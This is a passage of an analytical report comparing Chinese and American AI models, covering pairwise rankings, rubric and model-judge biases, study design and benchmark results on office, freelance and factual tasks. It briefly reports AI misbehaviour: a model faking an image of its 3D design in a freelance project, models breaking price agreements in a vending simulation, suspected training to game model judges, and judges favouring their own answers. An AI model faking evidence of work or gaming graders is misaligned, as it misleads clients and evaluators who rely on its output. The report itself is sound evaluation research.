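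- Judging the quality of others' work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred.

Carefully written tasks can make it possible to check parts of judgement. The Medicaid question, for example, has a right answer. A model can also have some of these skills and lack others. In November, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one blogger's impression of an American model, but people usually attribute that kind of unevenness to Chinese models.

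### Blind votes between two answers

Arena's visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing, and experts can do the same. The Bradley–Terry formula turns many such votes into a ranking:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the strengths of models i and j, estimated from the votes in the same way that IRT estimates abilities. This is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points.

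The formula can rank models that nobody has compared directly. If model A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both matchups. A should then beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This assumes that voters care about a single quality. If they prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, no set of strengths can match all three preferences.

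A ranking also needs enough comparisons to connect the items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) settles each pair by the experts' majority vote. It uses the Bradley–Terry model only for overall rankings, and only if the experts have compared each item with at least three others on average.

Votes from website visitors cost little, but visitors tend to favor what they can see quickly, such as length, headings and lists. Arena introduced a correction for this in 2024, after finding that length swayed votes more than formatting did. The correction adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers as terms in the formula, so that s excludes their effect. It can go too far if longer answers are more complete.

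Experts cost much more. For TASTE, ten researchers rated 135 proposals, with four rating each one, and then discussed their disagreements one-on-one. This took about 90 hours by Baig and colleagues' timings and produced 92 usable pairs, or about an hour of expert time per pair.

### Rubrics

Experts can also write a rubric in advance and have a grader score each answer against it. *Seeing and Understanding* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) uses separate seven-point scales for different kinds of task. Native Chinese speakers used these scales to grade how 17 Chinese and American models from early 2025 answered questions about images. Experts have to spend time writing a rubric for every kind of task, but graders with less expertise, or a model, can then apply it.

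A rubric misses whatever its writers didn't think of, and strict scoring can make a small difference look large. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission passes only if it meets every requirement of a detailed brief. Suppose each brief has 20 requirements. A model that meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently, passes 54% of assignments, while one that meets each 93% of the time passes 23%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that Astra more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate. A lead of a few percentage points on each requirement could produce that result.

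### Model judges

A tester can give another model the task and the answers and ask it to pick a winner or give a score, instead of paying people. This is cheap. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, collected 13,408 verdicts from four models using about 8.6 million tokens. That would cost about $21 at the prices DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in May. The answers were short, and long reports would cost more to judge.

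Some judges' verdicts depend on which answer comes first. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 11 models compare pairs of research ideas and then swapped the order. Ten kept the same verdict 71% to 93% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. Judging every pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes most of this bias, but discards information.

Many judges also favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank the eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking. This may not all be bias, since the longer answers may have been better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favoured longer answers and the fourth did not.

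Model judges are more reliable when one answer is objectively right. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two sets of results for Kimi K3 as a judge. It scored 93.5% and 80.5% on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one, but 59.0% and 62.4% on Arena-Expert, where the better answer is the one people preferred. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.46 between a model's scores and human scores for research proposals. It concludes that judges may reproduce typical human scores without reliably picking out the stronger proposals.

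Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. On seven sets of graded answers, the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) agreed with one another more often than with the reference labels. Developers can also train a model to get high scores from such judges, and thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at this.

### Outcomes

A tester can also measure the outcome of an answer instead of judging how it reads. A model can run a simulated business, with the final profit as its score, or do a freelance job that a paying client accepts or rejects. The tester doesn't have to define good judgement beforehand, but long simulations and real clients are expensive, and luck affects the results. If the standard deviation of profit across runs is half the average, detecting a 20% difference between two models takes about 100 runs of each.

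A model's profit in a simulation also depends on skills other than judgement, and the model may earn it by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. Grading by whether a client accepts the work is closer to how real work is judged, but the client may miss an error in a well-presented report.

Graders can judge research ideas by what other researchers do next. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, though citation speed also depends on fashion and the authors' fame. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. This method would count a brilliant idea that nobody pursued as a failure. But in a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so most of those proposals were probably weak rather than overlooked.

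### When the judge is related to the model it judges

American models judge many of the tests that compare Chinese and American models, so any favouritism could distort the measured gap. Ansari and colleagues measured favouritism by taking the average rank an answer received from the seven other judges and subtracting the rank it received from the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. For each developer, the table shows only the model that Ansari and colleagues class as more capable, although the judges ranked OpenAI's and Google's other models higher.

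| Model | Average rank from all judges | Extra places from its own judge | Comparisons its answer wins when it is the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |

The last column is a poor measure of bias. Opus 5 nearly always picks its own answer, but the other judges usually rank that answer first too. Qwen seems to favor itself less only because its answers were weak. Excluding each model's judgments of its own answers would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5.

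The judges showed this bias even though they didn't know who had written the answers, and revealing the names reduced it by only 8%. Removing the rubric left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study was published, so it doesn't show which judges were right.

Judges also seem to favour answers from other models by the same developer. Two models from the same developer ranked that developer's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. Ansari and colleagues don't separate a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for the other model's, but the two averages together imply about 1.4 places for its own and 1.2 for the other's.

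Chinese models show the same tendency as judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested two American model families, Llama and Gemma, and two Chinese ones, Qwen and Yi. Each family's judge favored its own family more than the other judges did, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Familiar style may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

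The effect doesn't appear in every study. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones and found no family preference in Qwen or Llama. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent favouritism in its GPT-5.4 and Gemini judges. The bias probably depends on the task and the judge, so testers have to measure it each time. None of these results shows that a Claude judge would favour Gemini over Kimi because Gemini is also American.

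Distillation adds a further complication, because a model used as a judge can favour models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three teachers as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own students, with a bias score of 28% for the copies of Qwen. Such a score would result if each judge gave its own student 64% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 36%. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama.

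If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, a Claude judge might rate Kimi too highly, which would make the gap look smaller. The same judge might favour Claude even more, which would make the gap look larger. We can't assume which effect is stronger.

A panel of both American and Chinese judges can test for this. If American judges prefer the American answer in 62% of comparisons and Chinese judges prefer it in 54% of the same comparisons, the eight-point difference comes from the judges. Human votes are still needed to show which group is closer to the truth. They can also reveal a bias that all the judges share, which could easily arise if Chinese developers trained their models on American outputs.

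The language of the test also affects the verdicts. Yin gave four judges, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same 419 comparisons in English and in Chinese. Between 11% and 14% of the verdicts changed, and all four judges were more accurate in English. When a judge compared an English answer with a Chinese translation of the same answer, it usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. So these judges make more mistakes in Chinese even though they don't favour English answers, and those mistakes would tend to hide real differences between models.

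### How far experts agree

If experts disagree about which answer is better, no model can match all of them. In TASTE, researchers at first agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having researchers discuss their ratings in pairs and by keeping only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. They estimate 77% agreement on the final 92 pairs of proposals, but this figure applies only to clear cases.

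More careful reading would remove some of the disagreement, since in 17% of the cases one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion.

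Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the experts' labels 87% of the time, not 100%. With the original 53% agreement, a perfect judge would match only 62%. Noisy labels also shrink the gap between models: if one model were right 20 percentage points more often than another, its score would be 15 points higher with the better labels and five points higher with the original ones.

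The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The standard error on 92 pairs is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

so the 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. The experts' 77%, which comes from 85 pairs, has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 17-point difference is then about two and a half times its own standard error, so the experts probably are better than Fable 5. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

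TASTE can't show which models have better judgement. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores had a standard deviation of about five points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The best of 19 guessers would typically score about 60%. Kimi K3, at 59%, was about one pair behind Fable 5. Fable 5's score may not be all luck, since it rose from 48% to 60% as the model spent more effort. But in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance. A model that guesses would score below 45% about one time in six, so even a score below chance may mean little.

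### A small comparison between two countries

A team with a modest budget could compare one leading American model with one leading Chinese model as follows.

1. Write 200 new tasks, 50 for each of the four parts of judgement. American professionals write half of them in English and mainland Chinese professionals write half in Chinese, so that neither model always has home advantage. *DLawBench* (2026) balances its legal tasks in a similar way, with separate rankings for Chinese and American law.
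2. Translate every task into the other language, have a bilingual editor check it, and run both models on both versions with the same budget.
3. Remove model names from the answers, including any a model gives itself, and convert the answers to the same plain formatting. Show them in random order and record their lengths.
4. Have three experts vote on each task, in one of the two languages chosen at random, with at least one expert from each country. Ask them to guess which answer is the American one. If they often guess correctly, the blinding has failed.
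5. Give all 400 pairs of answers, in both orders, to three American and three Chinese model judges, which makes 4,800 verdicts. *Jury Duty* (2026) used the same mix of judges, with prompts in both languages. The result should come from the experts' votes, with the model judges serving to measure bias.

At 15 minutes a vote, the experts would need 150 hours. The smallest lead the comparison could reliably detect is about

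2.8 × 0.5 / √n = 1.4 / √n

where n is the number of tasks, 0.5 / √n is the standard error when the models are about equal, and the factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold.

| Comparison | Tasks | Smallest detectable share of wins | In Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both languages, all four skills | 200 | 60% | 70 |
| One language | 100 | 64% | 100 |
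| One skill | 50 | 70% | 146 |

The design could detect a clear overall lead, but it would miss moderate differences within a single skill. It would also miss a lead as small as the 39 Arena points between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, which would take about 625 tasks to detect. Many published comparisons are much smaller. For example, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared plans by ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and human researchers for eight physics projects. With one verdict per project, a model would have to win practically every time for its lead to be distinguishable from chance.

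The model judges' bias would also be hard to measure precisely. If the difference between the American and Chinese judges' verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.4 per task, a test with 200 tasks could reliably detect only a bias of about eight percentage points or more. That is close to the largest bias that Awuni and colleagues found for one family.

Disagreement among the experts makes small leads harder to detect. Awuni and colleagues' two human raters agreed on 66.5% of pairs, which suggests that each was right about 79% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be right about 89% of the time. The American model's answer would then have to be better on about 63% of tasks to win the vote on 60%.

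If tasks are easy to write, the team would do better to use the same 600 votes on 600 tasks with one expert each, which would lower that 63% to about 60%. But then the team couldn't tell how often the experts agree, so it should still get three votes on some tasks.

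## Results on professional work and long tasks

Published tests of professional work do not adequately compare Chinese and American models. Most use tasks written in English, several rely on AI models to grade the work, and two of the best-known tests have included few or no Chinese models.

| Test | What the model does | What decides the score | Newest Chinese model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
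| GDPval-AA | 220 office tasks | A panel of model judges | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from four long office projects | American model judges | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated business for a year | The money left at the end | Kimi K3 (July 2026), in a version with rivals |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Human experts | None |
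| METR's time horizons | Software tasks of different lengths | Mostly programs | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) |

### Office work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of work tasks from 44 occupations. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The model gets a command line and a web browser. Judges then compare its work with another model's without knowing which model produced which.

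AA-Briefcase requires more sifting through source material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects created by experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey, each lasting several simulated weeks. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports with thousands of emails and chat messages, and some of the material is contradictory. The model must use these files to produce spreadsheets, presentations or memos. Judges check each output against a rubric and compare it with another model's for quality of analysis and presentation.

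The table gives ratings from late November for GDPval-AA and from early December for AA-Briefcase, which come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

| Model | Released (2026) | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | October | 1,857 | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 1,856 | 1,672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 1,838 | 1,811 |
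| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 1,830 | 1,781 |
| Qwen4-Max | November | 1,809 | 1,685 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1,767 | 1,669 |

On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is ten points behind Opus 5.5. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so this is a statistical tie. Moonshot reported a score of 1,846 for Kimi in its own table, slightly less than the independent score. Qwen4-Max is 57 points behind Opus 5.5, so judges would prefer Opus's work about 58% of the time. Both Chinese models rank above every Google model, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15.

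In June, reports already put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 above every OpenAI and Google model on GDPval-AA. At that time, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,531, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,818. The first version of the test used only Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Version 2, introduced in June, uses a rotating panel of leading models and lets agents take 250 turns instead of 100. Chinese models still rank near the top, so their success doesn't depend on one judge's preferences. The overall rankings on the Intelligence Index also stayed largely the same when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded that index's graders in August.

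GDPval-AA's tasks are public, though, so developers can train for them, and scores can rise quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an update to DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its rating from 1,189 to 1,559. By the Elo formula, the new version should beat the old one 89% of the time. Yet the model was no larger and answered the same share of factual questions correctly, so the update improved its office work without measurably increasing its knowledge.

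The gap is wider on AA-Briefcase, which is a private benchmark. Qwen4-Max trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 126 points, equivalent to losing about two comparisons in three. But the lag in months is short. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which score well above Qwen4-Max, and Fable 5.1, which scores just below it, all came out in September, about two months before Qwen4-Max. OpenAI again has no model in the top 15, although GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall on the Intelligence Index in November.

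All the AA-Briefcase judges are American models. Artificial Analysis uses one panel for the rubric and another for the comparisons, each with one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google. A single judge decides each verdict, so Claude decides about a third of them. If the Claude judge gave Claude models eight percentage points more wins than they deserved, about the largest bias that Awuni and colleagues found, their overall share of wins would rise by less than three percentage points. Removing that bias would cut Sonnet 5.5's lead over Qwen4-Max from 126 points to about 105, so favouritism of that size can't explain the gap. OpenAI's models haven't ranked near the top either, even though each panel includes a GPT judge.

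The current ratings aren't comparable with those from the summer, because version 1.1 allows for unreliable judges. It uses a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula, called Crowd-BT, in which

observed share of wins = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p is the share of wins that the two models' strengths imply and η (eta) is the judge's reliability. If p is 67% and η is 0.9, the better model wins only 64% of the recorded comparisons. Fitting the formula corrects for this, so the same verdicts produce wider gaps in the ratings.

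The July results are still useful because Artificial Analysis published the parts of the score separately. Kimi K3 ranked second overall to Fable 5 and was level with it on quality of analysis (1,754 to 1,744). It passed 51% of the rubric checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5, and was clearly weaker on presentation, scoring 1,471 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,660. Under the hypothesis, the deficit should have been largest in analysis, which requires the most judgement, and smallest on the rubric.

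Presentation scores may depend partly on whether a model views images of its output. At the June launch, the two models with the highest presentation scores, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, opened such images 21 and 12 times per task on average, while many lower-scoring models did so only a few times. Models that can't read images, such as GLM-5.2, can't check their slides this way.

### Finance, healthcare and tax assignments

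Chinese models do much worse on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests, in which agents must complete long professional assignments, often without being told exactly what needs to be done. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models fall short, but it has no obvious reason to favour one country. The table shows the results as of November 2026, along with those from two of Surge AI's other tests.

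| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17.0% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% | Tencent's Hy4 Preview, 6.4% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | Hy4 Preview, 1.6% |
| sudo L7 (software engineering) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, 16.7% |
| GDP.xlsx (questions about spreadsheets) | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% | GLM-5.3, 21.4% |

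These results probably understate the capabilities of the best Chinese models. Surge AI lists no score for Qwen4-Max on any of the five tests, and none for Kimi K3.1 Pro on healthcare, tax or spreadsheets. On finance, K3.1 Pro scored three times Kimi K3's 5.5%, and K3 came out just three months earlier.

The tax test also has a strict pass mark of 95% of the rubric. As on Harvey LAB-AA, this can make a modest difference in reliability look like a large difference in ability. But a client who needs a correct tax return may well care more about the pass rate than about the share of criteria met.

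The finance gap looks smaller when measured in months. Fable 5, released in June, scored 18.3%, slightly more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did in late October. That is a lag of at least four and a half months, similar to many estimates for maths and coding. The gap in points is so wide because American scores more than doubled between June and September.

The software engineering test bears most directly on judgement, because agents have to choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognise when working code should not be released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was a third of Sonnet 5.5's, as the hypothesis would predict. But Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else on this test, American or Chinese. Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 16.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 12.2%. On finance, by contrast, the Meta, Google and xAI models all beat Kimi by a wide margin.

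Tencent's results depend heavily on the test. Hy4 won the finance professionals' blind test, but Hy4 Preview scored 9.3% on DAYJOB: Finance, less than a quarter of Opus 5.5's score. The preview may be weaker than the finished model. Professionals can also prefer a model's answers even if it rarely completes a whole assignment to a high standard.

### A simulated business

In Vending-Bench 2, by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, so scoring needs no judge.

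On Vending-Bench 2, Chinese models differ from one another as much as they differ from American ones. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives $4,432 for Z.ai's GLM-5 and $1,198 for Kimi K2.5, both released in early 2026. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a second-hand account of the leaderboard from the spring, puts GLM-5.1 at $5,634, between Gemini 3 Pro ($5,478) and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ($5,940) and below Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($7,204). GLM-5.1 was two to five months behind, counting from the release dates of the two American models with the closest results.

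Five runs are too few to be sure of that order. If profits typically vary between runs by half their average, the standard error of a five-run average is about 22%, or more than $1,200 for GLM-5.1. Its shortfall against Sonnet 4.6 could then be due to chance. All these models earn far less than the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, so the test has room to separate better models.

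In the summer, Andon Labs had Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol run competing simulated vending machines on the same street and let them email one another. Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Profit in this version depends partly on the opponents and on whether a model breaks agreements, so it isn't a clean measure of business judgement.

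### Freelance projects and long software tasks

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to measuring whether a paying client would accept a model's work. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. For each project, three trained experts compare the model's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

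No model from a Chinese developer had a score as of July 2026. The list includes Manus, an agent product that began in China, but Manus is built on other companies' models. Coverage may be thin because human grading is slow and expensive. Running the model is a smaller obstacle. The usual limit is $50 per project, so running one Chinese model on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000.

The missing human grades matter because model judges can accept far more work than experts do, as the American results show. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that experts accepted 15.8% of Fable 5's projects, 8.3% of Opus 4.8's and 6.3% of GPT-5.5's. (Anthropic's own table from November gives 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2.) The center also built a model judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On the two newer models tested, the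 judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, more than twice the experts' rates. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D design. Detecting the fake required opening the design file, which model judges can't yet do reliably.

GDPval-AA may have the same weakness. Its June version set human performance at 1,000, so Fable 5's rating of 1,818 would mean that judges preferred its work to a professional's 99% of the time. Yet experts accepted less than a sixth of the same model's freelance projects. The freelance tasks involve far more visual design, but part of the difference may also come from the judges. The center's model judge still ranked models in nearly the same order as the experts did. We can therefore put some trust in Kimi K3.1 Pro's high rank on GDPval-AA, but much less in the claim that either country's models outperform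 professionals.

METR's time horizons are limited because the tasks can be long but are rarely open-ended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and hacking, with clear criteria that a program can check. METR records how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

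A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* says that Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025, has time horizons of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. This puts it about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, a lag of roughly eight months, which is longer than many estimates for the same period. The two horizons also imply that Kimi K2 Thinking would solve about 19% of four-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, would solve about 36% of them if its curve has the same slope.

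A year-old result is weak evidence about current Chinese models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. To test an open-weight model on private tasks, it also has to find a host that runs the model correctly and stores no data. METR is running out of tasks suitable for newer models too, since it considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

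### Writing and everyday answers

Chinese models get some of their best results when people vote on short answers. In Arena's general ratings from March 2026, the best Chinese model was only 39 points behind the leader. In July, The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reported that Kimi K3 ranked ninth on a combined text leaderboard but first in three professional categories, including law and government, and medicine.

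Votes by experts are more informative than votes by website visitors. For Surge AI's everyday ranking, doctors, lawyers and engineers read each answer in full and check its citations. Kimi K3 scored 1,077, compared with 1,099 for Fable 5 and 1,027 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those scores, experts would prefer Kimi K3's answer to Fable 5's about 47% of the time. GLM-5.3, at 1,067, was level with Claude Fable 5.1. In another ranking, where professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing, Kimi K3 scored 1,069 and Fable 5 scored 1,110.

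Both lists lack the strongest autumn models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They show that in the summer, Chinese models were close to the American frontier, and ahead of OpenAI's best listed model, on tasks scored only by a reader's judgement. The experts' verdicts therefore contradict the simplest form of the hypothesis.

### Length and openness

Many claims about Chinese models combine two separate difficulties, how long a task takes and how open-ended it is. Hidden tests can settle whether a coding project works even if it takes days, but no program can tell whether the advice in a strategy memo is good, though the memo may take only an hour to write.

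Surge AI's tests help to separate them, because three models from around the same time have scores on both short and long work.

| Kind of work | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday answers (experts' votes) | 1,099 | 1,077 | 1,027 |
| Writing (professional writers' votes) | 1,110 | 1,069 | 1,057 |
| Long finance assignments | 18.3% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| Long healthcare assignments | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

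Kimi K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in the votes on both kinds of short work but scores less than half as much on long finance assignments. All four tests are open-ended, so that can't explain the reversal. Ratings and pass rates are different units, and strict pass marks may exaggerate the gap on long work. But strict marking alone would not put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead on finance after it lost both votes.

The weaker Chinese results are therefore more closely related to how long a task is than to how open it is, though length in hours doesn't fully explain them. Kimi K3.1 Pro does as well as Opus 5.5 on the long tasks of Terminal-Bench, while GLM-5.2 fell far behind when translating whole programs. On the Remote Labor Index, American models were no less successful on projects that took the freelancer longer. Some tasks that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music, can be too hard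 for a model.

The amount of material to search may matter more. On AA-Briefcase, the strongest models passed about 55% of rubric checks that needed only the instructions but about 40% of checks that needed five or more files, and the drop was larger for weaker models. The DAYJOB tax test supplies 1,789 files for 50 assignments, about 36 per assignment. These tests reward a model for finding nearly everything that matters and making few mistakes, and small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

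Part of the hypothesis could still be true, because finding what matters in a pile of documents is a form of judgement. Chinese models don't seem much worse at choosing a good answer to a short question, but they may be worse at finding the fact on page 30 of the twelfth file that changes the answer. Artificial Analysis could test this by publishing each model's AA-Briefcase pass rates by the number of files a check requires. If Chinese and American models scored similarly on checks that required no files, and the gap grew as the number of files rose, the weakness would be in handling the material.

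None of these tests is as open-ended as real professional work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. A consultant often has to work out the client's problem before writing anything, and the client may change it halfway through. The available results can't show which country's models would do better at that kind of work.

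### Tests in Chinese

Chinese models may gain ground when people use them in Chinese. The University of Hong Kong's business school has run some of the broadest Chinese-language comparisons of Chinese and American models. Its *LLM Reasoning* tested 36 models on logical inference and reasoning in context. In August 2025, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall, although GPT-5 was already out.

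American models led when the same school tested reasoning about images in Chinese. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, reports an accuracy of 91% for GPT-5, 90% for GPT-4.1 and 87% for o3, all from OpenAI, compared with 85% for the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 Pro. Both tests were in Chinese, so testing in Chinese isn't enough to put Chinese models ahead. They may have been weaker at reasoning about images.

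Neither ranking shows how much the language itself matters. For that, a tester has to give the same models matching questions in both languages and calculate

language effect = (A − C in English) − (A − C in Chinese)

where A is the American model's score and C is the Chinese model's. If the American model leads by eight points in English and by three in Chinese, the language effect is five points in the Chinese model's favour. A Chinese model could top a list in Chinese with no language effect at all, if it would also have topped the English one.

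Artificial Analysis runs a suitable test, Global-MMLU-Lite, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including English and Chinese. If both models score around 90% and the errors are independent, the language effect has a standard error of about three points, so only an effect of six points or more would be distinguishable from chance. But multiple-choice questions test knowledge more than judgement, and they can't show whether a business letter sounds natural to a reader in Shanghai. Testing that would require new writing tasks in both languages and native speakers to judge the answers, especially since the model judges in Yin's experiment made more mistakes in Chinese.

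## Results on calibration, disagreement and political constraint

Tests of professional work grade the finished document, so they seldom show how a model responds when it lacks a fact, when its user is mistaken or when the subject is politically sensitive. Other tests measure each of these behaviors separately.

### Admitting ignorance

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model claims 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Few published comparisons of Chinese and American models report calibration directly. HLE-Diamond prompts models to give a confidence score with every answer, but Artificial Analysis reports only how many answers were right.

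AA-Omniscience measures something simpler, which is whether a model answers a question or declines. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without a search tool. The net score is

net score = % right − % wrong

and partial answers and refusals count as zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, present this penalty as its distinguishing feature, since a plain accuracy score costs a model nothing for a wrong guess.

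If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. The best policy is therefore to answer only the questions it is more likely than not to get right. A model can follow this policy only if it can distinguish those questions from the rest.

Two American models show how a model that attempts more questions can have higher accuracy but a lower net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score, and Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate, as of late 2026. The other figures in the table are calculated from these using the metrics' definitions, with rounding.

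| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial answer or none | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but when it didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but led on the net score because it declined to answer far more often.

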